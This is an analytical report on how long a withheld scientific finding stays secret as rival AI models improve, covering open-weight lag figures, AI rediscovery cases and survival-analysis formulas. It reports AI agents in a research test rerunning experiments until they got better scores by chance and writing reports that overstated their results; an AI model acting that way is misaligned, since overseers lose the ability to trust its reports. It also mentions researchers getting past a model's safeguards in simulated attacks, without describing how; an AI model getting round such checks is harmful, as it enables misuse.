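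Publishing a defence can also reveal the danger it addresses. The Decoder reports that Anand needed 30 minutes and a language model to turn a published fix into a working attack. Bagnall concludes that projects should still coordinate their fixes so that everyone can install them at the same time, even if secrecy about the flaws no longer works. A laboratory that releases a countermeasure to a danger not yet publicly known runs a similar risk, because outsiders may work out what the countermeasure is for.

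The kernel developers' compromise of announcing the flaw but withholding the reproducer may not transfer either. As with Ellis's discovery, knowing that a result exists may be most of what an outsider needs to rediscover it.

Two other differences affect how a custodian should use the records. Programmers sometimes remove a flaw without noticing it when they rewrite old code, and RAND's data include flaws that disappeared this way, whereas a scientific fact remains available to every later searcher. People who find software flaws also have reasons to report them, because companies pay rewards and give public credit. People who rediscover a dangerous scientific result have much less reason to report it, and no central place to do so. A lack of reported duplicates is therefore much weaker evidence for a custodian than for a software maintainer that nobody else has made the same discovery.

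Most withheld findings will have tens of searchers at most. If 20 groups have the means and the interest, and each has a 1 per cent chance of reaching the result in a year, the chance that at least one does is 18 per cent, not far from the rates for major inventions. If AI models raise each group's chance to 5 per cent, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 64 per cent, even if no new groups enter the field.

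## Whether a rival AI would find the same thing

Better AI models raise an outside group's chance of finding a withheld result only if the group has such a model and thinks to ask it the right question. A rival company may already have a model as good as the custodian's and never ask. With a famous question, thousands of people may ask before any model they use can answer it. The custodian therefore has to estimate when rival models will be able to find the result, whether anyone will ask them the right question, and how often they will answer it correctly. If an outsider gets the result, the custodian also has to judge whether it was rediscovered or leaked.

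### How far rivals trail the leaders

The leading companies' models are close in capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 23 October that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174 by 11 November. Because the order changes this fast, a custodian who uses one of these models should assume that a competitor will have something as good within a few months, if it doesn't already. Companies also withhold some models for a time, and a public index can't rank those.

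Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail by longer but are more useful to someone with bad intentions. A company that serves a closed model can refuse dangerous questions, watch for misuse and ban users, but it loses those controls once people have the weights. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attacks. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had similar concerns about the previous version, GLM-5.2, which blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did.

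Researchers measure the lag by giving open and closed models the same tests and finding when a closed model first did as well as the best open one does now. CAISI models the probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly as 1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)), where θ*ᵢ* is the model's ability and δ*ⱼ* is the question's difficulty. It estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, with equal weight for cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and plots ability against release date.

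In April 2026 this method put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested, about eight months behind the American leaders. DeepSeek's own results made it look only two months behind. CAISI chose its tests in advance, including some that are not public, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on those.

*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. It measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several scores in September 2024 that DeepSeek R1 passed 4.3 months later. The lag was 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones, probably because developers train towards public tests or let the questions slip into their training data. A withheld finding is not in anyone's training data, so the lag on private tests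 is the better guide. It may be slightly too long, because testers often run open models through outside services that sometimes degrade their performance.

On CAISI's two natural science tests the lag almost disappears. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74 and 90 per cent, against 72 and 91 for Claude Opus 4.6, a model about two months older. But the small and cheap GPT-5.4 mini scored 74 and 87, so the tests barely separate the models and are weak evidence that open models are only two months behind in science. The tests also cover only questions whose answers are already known.

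Government testers have studied cyber security most closely. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from this estimate. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

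An average lag can hide a step that a model cannot do at all. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) scored Kimi K3, another Chinese model, at 32 per cent on a test of building software attacks, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24 per cent. But Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious stage, running its own code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models reached it in 20 on average. If a withheld finding depends on one very hard step, the lag on that step matters more than the average lag.

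| Source | Date | Comparison | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall | about 3 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall, since January | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | Public tests | 4–6 months |
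| CAISI | 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Cyber security | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber security | 6–7 months |

All of these figures give the age of closed models that open ones have already matched, but a custodian wants to know when open models will match today's best closed model. In July, UK AISI would not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump in cyber ability that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had made in April. By late September, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could, so an open-weight model took about five months to make the same jump.

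A custodian whose scientific predictor relies on a leading model could reasonably plan on a lag of zero to three months for other leading companies and four to ten months for open-weight models. The lag could be much longer if the predictor also learned from private laboratory data, because improving a rival model's capabilities wouldn't give it those data.

### Who will ask the question

In 2026 two groups used the same AI model to solve the same problem in quantum cryptography and submitted their papers on the same day. Prabhanjan Ananth of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Amit Sahai of the University of California, Los Angeles, submitted theirs at 10:35 a.m. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, followed 3 hours and 18 minutes later. One of Ananth's students, a friend of Ragavan's, noticed the overlap before either paper was public,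 according to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*.

The problem concerned unclonable encryption. Nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, and cryptographers want to use this to stop an eavesdropper from splitting an encrypted message into two copies that the key would later unlock. Cryptographers had worked on the modern version since 2019, and Ragavan had tried and failed to solve this problem a couple of years before. After hearing it posed at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, Ragavan and Sahai, in separate efforts, both turned to OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. About two weeks later, both efforts had produced proofs.

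Ragavan let the model work for two hours at a time, checked its progress and redirected it, while Ananth and Sahai ran it inside a system built in Los Angeles to propose and criticise solutions. Since the results still coincided, the shared question and model probably mattered more than how each side worked. If Ananth and Sahai had withheld their proof, its shelf life would have been a little over three hours.

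The shared talk explains much of the timing, because it gave both sides a precise question in the same month, just as a model able to answer it came out. Ananth was not surprised by the overlap, because everybody has access to the model, and described a new habit of trying AI first on any open problem that someone mentions. One pair of papers isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, but it shows that a withheld finding has little protection against rediscovery when the question is public and the model is for sale.

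A list of open problems can have the same effect as a talk. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and people now regularly work through it with AI. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes using a Google system called Aletheia on the 700 problems then marked open, between 2 and 9 December 2025. The work yielded 13 useful answers, but other people had independently obtained five of them before the paper was published at the end of January.

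In two of those five cases, Aletheia had found a solution that was already published. Excluding answers of that kind leaves eight, and outsiders matched three of them in about seven weeks. At that rate they would have matched nearly all eight within a year, although they probably matched the easiest first. This is far faster than any starting rate based on papers or patents, but it applies to modest results. Feng and colleagues thought the right expert could have solved any of the problems easily.

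Few dangerous findings will be answers to problems on a public list. Adamczewski and Bloom stress in *FrontierMath Erdős* that solving a stated problem and finding one worth stating are different abilities, and that in much of mathematics finding the right question is the harder part. If a custodian's staff reached a withheld finding by asking an unusual question, a stronger rival model does little to shorten the finding's shelf life until someone else thinks of the same question. That protection is weaker against people who set AI agents to search a whole field for anything interesting, because they don't need to think of the exact question.

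### How often the answer is right

Tests on unpublished results come closest to an experiment on withheld findings. In the First Proof project, mathematicians contributed problems from their own research that they had already solved, with short proofs that had never been online. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the second round, where the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems. Thirty expert referees reviewed the 39 submissions without knowing which system had written each one. For seven of the ten problems, at least one submission received a passing grade.

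So an outsider with access to all four systems could have recovered most of these unpublished results if given the exact problem. That is a big condition, because a precisely worded problem reveals part of the finding. The organisers also wanted short proofs, which excludes results that took hundreds of pages to prove.

Adamczewski and Bloom built a harder test from 68 of Erdős's conjectures that nobody had settled by August 2026. Bloom chose them because a solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68. Two older OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable settled none.

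If GPT-6 Astra's two solutions had been withheld, an outsider using any of the other four models would not have found them at that budget. That protection would have lasted until GPT-6 Astra went on sale or a rival caught up. Some of the failures may be due to the difficulty of writing proofs in Lean, and others to small budgets. GPT-6 Astra settled three more of the conjectures in further attempts, some with larger budgets.

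A custodian can use those repeated attempts to judge how reliably one model finds the same result. GPT-6 Astra disproved one conjecture in all six attempts, at $47 to $271 per attempt, and proved another in all four. It disproved a third in two attempts out of four. Erdős had called that one perhaps his first serious problem. It proved two more in one attempt out of three. Another 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures, two to five on each, all failed.

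A finding that turns up on every attempt will be available to anyone who asks the same model. One that turns up a third of the time is hardly safer, because if ten outsiders each make one independent attempt, the probability that at least one succeeds is 98 per cent. Three failed attempts on a single problem are compatible with a success rate as high as 63 per cent, using the usual 95 per cent confidence limit, so a custodian who repeats a question three times without getting the answer again has learned little. Taken together, the 172 failures on those 56 conjectures put the average success rate below about 2 per cent.

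A mathematician with a Lean proof knows that it is right, but most outsiders would have to pick a correct answer out of many wrong ones. Aletheia's own checking reduced its 700 answers to 212 candidates. Human experts could mark 200 of these as right or wrong, and they found 137 fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a trivial or misread version of the question, which left 13 useful answers. Someone searching a similar set for a dangerous result would have the right answer but only about a one in fifteen chance of picking it.

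### When the answer needs experiments

AI models have done less well at recovering results that depend on a long series of experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test built around Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method in which an AI model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had already published the method, but only after the tested models' training data ended. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours and had to invent an improvement on a strong existing method without internet access.

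GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 per cent after adjusting for a considerable slowdown in training and excluding gains from rerunning near-identical experiments. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Neither model rediscovered the human method. Both repeated runs until they got better scores by chance, then wrote reports that overstated how strong and original the results were.

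GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out during the project, also fell short of the original method, even though their training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a partial copy of the method. Claude Fable 5.1 started to build the method but abandoned it after several bad results. An outsider's model might therefore arrive at a withheld finding and discard it because the first experiments failed.

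*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a similar result from a test based on two unpublished conference papers. Agents received each paper's central question, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing, and the papers' human authors graded their work. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers and one training method are a small sample, and all three come from AI research, so they are weak evidence about chemistry or biology.

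In the best-known case from biology, an AI proposed an explanation that researchers had already found but not yet published. José Penadés of Imperial College London and his colleagues had spent years working out how one family of parasitic DNA spreads among many species of bacteria. They found that the DNA travels in shells that pick up tails from different viruses, and that the tail determines which bacteria it can enter. Before publishing, they put the question to Google's AI co-scientist, a group of AI agents that propose and rank hypotheses. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis matched theirs (Penadés, Gottweis and colleagues, 2025, *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer crucial to bacterial evolution*).

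Much of that was already in print. Two years earlier, members of the same group had published *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature* (Alqurainy and colleagues, 2023). The remaining step was to realize that the tails could come from viruses that infect other species. The question given to the AI was also written by people who already knew the answer. The case is good evidence that AI can supply the last missing step, but weaker evidence that it could have found the whole mechanism unprompted.

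The co-scientist also produced only a hypothesis. Penadés's group had done the experiments that showed it was true. An outsider with only the ranked list of hypotheses would still have had to do them, but would have known which experiment to try first, and that can save years.

Laboratory work therefore extends the shelf life of a prediction by an amount that depends on the experiment. A test that needs common equipment and a week of a technician's time adds almost nothing to the capability lag. One that needs rare materials or a specialised facility may add years, as the shortage of pure graphite did in wartime Germany. The custodian's own result may also be untested, and confirming it in a laboratory would mean telling more people about it.

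### Rediscovery, or something in the prompt

Two disputes in the autumn of 2026 show how hard it can be to establish that a second AI finding was independent. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars. The computer-checked proof showed that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours.

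The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen (*Why would you ruin your career?*, Live Science, 2026). Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, also made with a lot of help from AI, that needs no outside force.

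Both sides may be telling the truth as they know it. Hearing that a respected mathematician is making progress with a certain method is a strong clue, even if nobody shares any of the proof. Once Ellis thought to ask whether public-key encryption was possible, he needed only minutes to show that it was. A company that can put 10,000 agents on a problem within days can hear a rumour and reach the result before the people the rumour came from have finished writing up their work.

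The other dispute concerns biology. Anthropic announced in September that about 950 agents running its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. In *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

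Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had steered the search more than the company suggested. According to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026), Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't read them. If that is right, the two teams found the system independently, and a broad search by agents found it without using anyone's unpublished notes. In early October nobody yet knew what the enzymes do, so laboratory work was still needed, whichever team was first.

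Such disputes are hard to settle because a prompt can contain most of a discovery. A scientist who asks a hosted model for help with an unpublished result sends the company the question, the partial answer and often the data. The company may store the transcript or let staff read it in some circumstances, and some companies use transcripts for training. Outsiders can't inspect any of this, so they must rely on the company's description of its rules. Merton's cases of forgotten reading raised the same difficulty, but a historian could look up what a scientist had published or kept on their bookshelves.

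An AI's apparent discovery may also come from published work. Feng and colleagues later found existing solutions to three of the problems that Aletheia had appeared to solve by itself, one of them in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper. They searched the system's recorded reasoning and saw no sign of copying, but could not rule out that it had learned the answers in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". Shortly before submitting the quantum cryptography paper, Ananth remembered that the construction the model first proposed was in a paper from earlier that year. The new part was the proof that the construction was secure.

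A custodian should therefore search the literature before assuming that a predictor's answer is new. If the answer is in an old paper that few people read, any rival model trained on the same text may repeat it, and withholding it protects very little. The custodian's next step also depends on whether the finding leaked or was rediscovered. If it leaked through prompts, the custodian can move the work to its own machines and protect its other secrets, but better security would not have prevented a true rediscovery.

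### Whether different models think alike

In Echo's search for software flaws, three models mostly reported different flaws. Studies of ordinary questions have found far more agreement between models. In 2025 Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same company agreed more than others, but large and accurate models made highly correlated errors even across companies.

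Different models also tend to give similar answers to open-ended requests. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers fell into two groups, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver.

These results are compatible with Echo's. A model asked for a metaphor gives its most likely answer, and models trained on much the same text share the same likely answers. But a search through a large program could stop at thousands of places, and each model stops at only a few. A custodian should ask which of these cases the withheld finding resembles. A rival model of equal ability will probably give the same finding if it is the obvious answer to a question, but the next search may well miss it if it was one of many candidates in a long search.

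Rival models can reach the same result by different arguments. Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression is that GPT-6 Astra's six disproofs of one conjecture used three distinct arguments, and its four proofs of another also used three. A rival that reasons differently would therefore not necessarily take longer to find the same result.

Some rival models resemble the leading ones because they were trained to copy them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Developers extract capabilities by collecting a model's answers in bulk and training a new model on them. The new model won't contain a withheld finding that was never among those answers, but it may reason in ways similar to the original. Such copying is also one reason the capability lag is months instead of years.

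Shared tendencies also make the models' failures less reassuring. If five rival models all miss a result, they may have the same weakness, in which case the custodian has learned little more than if one had missed it. A new generation without that weakness could then make all five companies' models capable of finding the result within a few months of one another.

### Days, months or years

A predictor's finding is likely to stay unique for only days or weeks if specialists already state the question in talks or on lists, a commercially available model answers it in most attempts, and the answer is easy to check. The quantum cryptography proofs met all three conditions. A dangerous result would also meet them if it answered a question many biologists are asking and a standard test could confirm it.

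A shelf life of months is more likely if only the newest model can find the answer. Competitors may catch up with that model in a few months, and open-weight models have recently taken four to ten months. If competitors' models would refuse the question, the open-weight delay matters more. Any necessary experiments add to either delay, unless the rival can start them early. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the leading ones within a year, so after a year, a custodian can't assume a rival will need much equipment for the AI part of the work.

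Others may take years to reach a withheld finding if they have no reason to ask the question, or if the answer depends on data that only the custodian holds. Long and specialised laboratory work can also delay them, provided that the prediction is of no use without it. A long search that happened to turn up one result among thousands may also be hard to repeat, but this is the least dependable of the four protections because searches are getting cheaper and more people are running them.

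The custodian can check some of this directly by putting the question to older models and the best open-weight ones, and again to newer models as they come out. It should run them many times on its own machines and word the question as an outsider would, without hints from the answer. It should not put the question to a competitor's hosted model, because the prompt would reveal the question to an outsider who might otherwise take years to think of it.

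## Calculating the expected shelf life

A custodian can estimate a finding's shelf life from a starting rate for human laboratories and a guess at how far rival models lag. Medical statisticians have methods for this, because estimating how long a finding will stay secret is much like estimating how long patients will live after a diagnosis. The inputs in all the examples here are illustrative. They lie within the range of the evidence on papers, old secrets and AI models, but nobody has measured them for a real withheld finding.

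### From a yearly chance to a rate

Yearly chances can't simply be added together. If two laboratories each have a 50 per cent chance of reaching a result this year, the chance that at least one does is 75 per cent, not 100. Rates are easier to combine because they can be added. *Survival Analysis Part I* distinguishes survival, the probability that an event has not happened by a given time, from hazard, the rate at which it happens among those who have not yet experienced it. For a withheld finding, the event is an outsider getting hold of it.

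Suppose others rediscover a withheld finding at a constant rate of *r* a year. If we divide *T* years into *n* short steps, the chance of rediscovery in each step is about *rT*/*n*, and the chance of no rediscovery in any step is (1 − *rT*/*n*)^*n*. As the steps get shorter, this approaches *e*^(−*rT*), the probability that no one has rediscovered the finding after *T* years.

A probability *p* over *t* years converts to a rate *r* = −ln(1 − *p*)/*t*, and the rate converts back with *p* = 1 − exp(−*rt*). *Evaluating the health and health economic impact of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a protocol for a study of delayed cancer care in Belgium, uses the same two equations to turn published risks into model inputs. Clancy took the square root of 0.98 to find the yearly risk for a project with a 2 per cent chance of being scooped over two years. The equivalent rate is −ln(0.98)/2, or about 0.0101 a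 year.

The yearly chance and the yearly rate are nearly equal when the risk is small. A 3 per cent chance, for example, corresponds to a rate of 0.0305. The difference grows with the risk, so a rate of 0.2 corresponds to an 18 per cent chance in a year, and a rate of 2 to an 86 per cent chance. A rate above 1 means that the average wait is less than a year.

A constant rate also means that a finding kept secret for ten years is exactly as likely to stay secret another year as one withheld yesterday. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) notes that only the exponential survival curve has this memoryless property. Assuming a constant rate is convenient over a year or two but unrealistic over twenty years.

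### Three rates over two years

A custodian often needs secrecy for a limited period, for instance until a countermeasure is ready. The useful quantity is then the expected protected time, which is the average time the finding stays secret within that period. *Restricted mean survival time* shows that this equals the area under the survival curve up to the end of the period. Each short slice of time contributes its length multiplied by the probability that the finding is still secret then. With a constant rediscovery rate *r* and a period of length *T*, the expected protected time is (1 − exp(−*rT*))/*r*.

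| Rate per year (illustrative) | Chance of loss in one year | Still unfound after 2 years | Expected protected time out of 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3% | 94% | 1.94 years |
| 0.2 | 18% | 67% | 1.65 years |
| 2 | 86% | 2% | 0.49 years |

The lowest rate, 0.03, is about right for an average research paper, and the middle rate, 0.2, matches the Defense Science Board's guess that tightly held secrets last five years. The highest rate, 2, might apply to a question that people are already asking a model that can answer it. Raising the rate from 0.03 to 0.2 shortens protection by only three and a half months, although the rate is almost seven times as high, while raising it from 0.2 to 2 shortens protection by fourteen months.

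The mean can also be calculated with no time limit. *A Causal Framework for Making Individualized Treatment Decisions in Oncology* gives the mean for a constant rate *r* as 1/*r* and the median as ln(2)/*r*. For a rate of 0.03, these are about 33 and 23 years. Neither number is reliable enough for planning, since both depend on the rate staying at 0.03 for decades, while the two-year figure only requires it to hold for two years.

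### Laboratories, rival models and leaks

An outsider can get the finding from a human laboratory, from a rival model or through a leak. The secret has to survive all three, so if these routes are independent, their survival probabilities multiply and their rates add. *Stacked probability plots of the extended illness-death model using constant transition hazards* treats patients who can leave a state of health in several ways, with a separate rate for each exit. Each rate is the number of exits of that type divided by the total time at risk. The same calculation gave 19 per cent a year for wartime and cryptographic secrecy, from five rediscoveries in 27 years.

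Leaks need their own rate because studies of rediscovery mostly leave them out. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, points out that RAND's study of secret software flaws did not address the theft of hacking tools, although thieves had recently taken some from American intelligence agencies. Herr and colleagues looked at five serious flaws in one of these stolen collections, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published. Others had previously found and fixed only one of the five, so the leak revealed four flaws that rediscovery had not.

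Suppose ten people know a finding and each adds 0.005 a year to the leak rate, for a total of 0.05. If the laboratory rate is 0.03 and no rival model is expected, the combined rate is 0.08. The leaks lower the chance that the finding is still secret after two years from 94 to 85 per cent. When rates are constant, each route's share of the losses equals its share of the combined rate, so five out of eight losses would be leaks. The custodian can reduce the leak rate, for instance by telling fewer people.

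Unlike the other two routes, rival models can have a rate close to zero until one of them becomes good enough. Suppose laboratories contribute 0.03 a year throughout, there are no leaks, and a capable rival arrives after eight months and adds 2 a year. The exponent is the sum of each rate multiplied by the time it applies. Over two years, that is 0.03 × 2 + 2 × 1.33, or about 2.73, so the chance that the finding is still unknown to others is exp(−2.73), or 6.5 per cent.

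The protected time comes in two parts. The first eight months contribute 0.66 of a year, almost the maximum, and the finding has a 98 per cent chance of still being secret when the rival arrives. The remaining sixteen months contribute only 0.45 of a year, because the secret usually doesn't last long once the rival is there. The total is 1.11 years. In general, if the laboratory rate is *r*, the rival adds *m*, and it arrives after *L* years, the protected time is

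(1 − exp(−*rL*))/*r* + exp(−*rL*) × (1 − exp(−(*r* + *m*)(*T* − *L*)))/(*r* + *m*).

| One change to the late-rival example (all inputs illustrative) | Still unfound after 2 years | Expected protected time |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 6.5% | 1.11 years |
| Laboratory rate 0.06 instead of 0.03 | 6.2% | 1.09 years |
| Leak rate of 0.05 added | 5.9% | 1.08 years |
| Rival adds 4 instead of 2 | 0.5% | 0.90 years |
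| Rival adds 1 instead of 2 | 25% | 1.37 years |
| Rival arrives after 4 months | 3% | 0.80 years |
| Rival arrives after 16 months | 25% | 1.66 years |

The expected shelf life depends most on when the rival arrives. Doubling the wait for it adds six and a half months of protection, while doubling the laboratory rate removes about a week. A custodian in this position should therefore put a lot of effort into finding out when a rival will be capable of making the discovery and whether anyone will ask it the question, and little into deciding whether the laboratory rate is 3 or 6 per cent. If nobody will ask, *m* is close to zero, and only laboratories and leaks matter.

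Two of the rows end with 25 per cent of findings not yet rediscovered, but their protected time differs by three and a half months. In one, the risk of rediscovery is very low for sixteen months and then very high, while in the other it starts sooner but is milder. A custodian therefore needs to know the protected time as well as the final percentage.

### When nobody knows the rate

The examples so far use a known rate, but no custodian will know the rate. Suppose the custodian thinks 0.03, 0.2 and 2 are equally likely. Because the finding has only one of these rates, the right method is to calculate the outcome for each and average the outcomes. This gives a 54 per cent chance of lasting two years and an expected 1.36 years of protection. Averaging the rates first and putting the result, 0.74, into the formula gives 23 per cent and 1.04 years. Those figures are too pessimistic because the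 rate of 2 dominates the average, even though the secret can be lost only once.

The same arithmetic applies when rates differ from one finding to another. *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* describes an imaginary trial in which half the patients carry an undiscovered genetic risk. In the untreated group, carriers die at a rate of 0.5 and the others at 0.1. If half of all withheld findings were easy, with a discovery rate of 0.5 per year, and half were hard, with a rate of 0.1, the average rate would start at 0.3. After five years, outsiders would have found 92 per cent of the easy findings but only 39 per cent of the hard ones. The average rate among the remaining findings would have fallen to 0.15 because 88 per cent of them would be hard, even though the rate for each finding had stayed the same.

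Real findings don't come in two kinds, and statisticians often use a gamma distribution to describe a spread of rates. It has a shape *k* and a scale *b*, and its mean is *kb*. Averaging exp(−*rt*) over all the rates in the distribution gives a short formula for the proportion still unfound after *t* years:

(1 + *bt*)^(−*k*).

*Individual frailty excess hazard models in cancer epidemiology* uses a version of this formula for patients who differ in ways that doctors have not measured. Among the findings not yet found by time *t*, the average rate is *kb*/(1 + *bt*), which falls as *t* increases.

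For example, if *k* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.4, the average rate starts at 0.2, but rates vary widely. Half of all findings have a rate below about 0.09, and one in nine has a rate above 0.5. After five years without rediscovery, the average rate among the remaining findings is 0.2/3, or 0.067, because findings that last that long are probably harder to discover.

| Years | Still unfound, every rate 0.2 | Still unfound, rates vary around 0.2 |
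|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 37% | 58% |
| 20 | 2% | 33% |

Over two years, the variation adds only about three weeks to the expected protected time. Over ten years, it adds almost two years, raising the expected time from 4.3 to 6.2 years. The mean shelf life is finite only if *k* is above 1. With these values it is infinite, because a few findings with rates near zero last long enough to keep pushing the average up. An "expected shelf life" quoted without a time limit therefore relies on an assumption about the hardest findings, for which there is the least evidence.

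The rate at which second finders reported Chrome's serious flaws also fell, from 0.86 a year in the first month to 0.04 a year over the next eleven months, though fixes explain some of that drop. *Nonproportional hazards and unobserved heterogeneity in clustered survival data* warns that when high-risk cases drop out, the result can look just like a real change in the risk. For a custodian, a falling rate might mean that the remaining findings are hard to rediscover, or only that people have stopped looking.

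Five years without news of a rediscovery are also evidence that none occurred only if the custodian would have heard of one. RAND could not be sure of that for flaws that rival governments kept secret.

### Checking the formulas against RAND's flaws

RAND's records are a useful check because they cover secrets that lasted for years. Ablon reports that in a typical year, others found and disclosed 5.7 per cent of the flaws in the collection. If that chance were constant, 1 − 0.943^14, or 56 per cent, would have become public after 14 years. RAND's figure for the whole 14 years was 40 per cent.

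The shortfall has a simpler explanation than hard flaws outlasting easy ones. The private group kept adding flaws throughout the 14 years, so a flaw it acquired in 2015 had only about a year to become public. *Edward L. Kaplan and the Kaplan-Meier Survival Curve* describes the same error in medicine, where survival looks too high if researchers assume that patients they observed only briefly stayed alive until the study ended. If the group had acquired its flaws evenly over the 14 years, a constant yearly chance of 5.7 per cent would have exposed only about 32 per cent of them. The 40 per cent therefore suggests a yearly chance nearer 8 per cent, rather than one that falls with time.

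The 90-day figure doesn't match the annual rate either. At 5.7 per cent a year, 1.4 per cent of the flaws should become public in 90 days, but RAND's median was 0.87 per cent. Ablon warns that the choice of interval changes the result significantly. A custodian who compounds any of these percentages over a different interval will get a result inconsistent with the others.

RAND's survival curve is better evidence, because it accounts for flaws that the group had held only briefly. A quarter of the flaws were public after 1.51 years, a rate of 0.19 per year. Another half became public between then and 9.53 years, a rate of 0.14 per year. The rate fell, but far less than in the example with *k* = 0.5. A gamma curve through those two points has a *k* of about 2.2 and a *b* of about 0.09.

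That curve has a mean of roughly nine years. RAND's average of 6.9 years came from fitting an exponential curve, which assumes a constant rate. Two data points are too few to show which curve is more accurate, but the two-year gap comes almost entirely from what each curve assumes about the flaws that lasted longest.

### Better models push the rate back up

This would reassure a custodian with an old secret if searchers stayed the same, but AI models keep improving. Demographers have studied a similar pair of opposing forces in human ageing. Böhnstedt, Gampe and Putter (2021), in *Information measures and design issues in the study of mortality deceleration*, start from the observation that death rates rise exponentially from middle age. At very high ages the rise seems to slow. One explanation is that frail people die first, so the average risk among those left rises more slowly than each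 person's own risk.

Their formula carries over to withheld findings. Let *a* be the average rate at the start, let every finding's rate grow by *g* a year (continuously), and let *v* be 1/*k*, which measures how much the findings differ. The average rate among those still unfound after *t* years is

*a* exp(*gt*) / (1 + *v*(*a*/*g*)(exp(*gt*) − 1)).

The numerator is the effect of better searchers, and the denominator is the effect of losing the easy findings first. With the same illustrative values as before, *a* is 0.2 and *v* is 2. The two effects cancel when *g* is 0.4, so that each finding's rate rises by 49 per cent a year. The average then stays at 0.2 for as long as the growth lasts. If capability grows more slowly, the average falls over time, and the custodian can treat years without a rediscovery as a good sign. The average rises if capability grows faster, even though the remaining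 findings are the hard ones.

Suppose progress doubles every finding's rate each year. After five years, each finding's rate is 32 times higher than at the start, but the average rate among the findings not yet discovered has risen only from 0.2 to 0.34. Outsiders have discovered 77 per cent of the findings by then, compared with 42 per cent if models had not improved. Someone who looked only at the average would greatly underestimate how much the searchers had improved.

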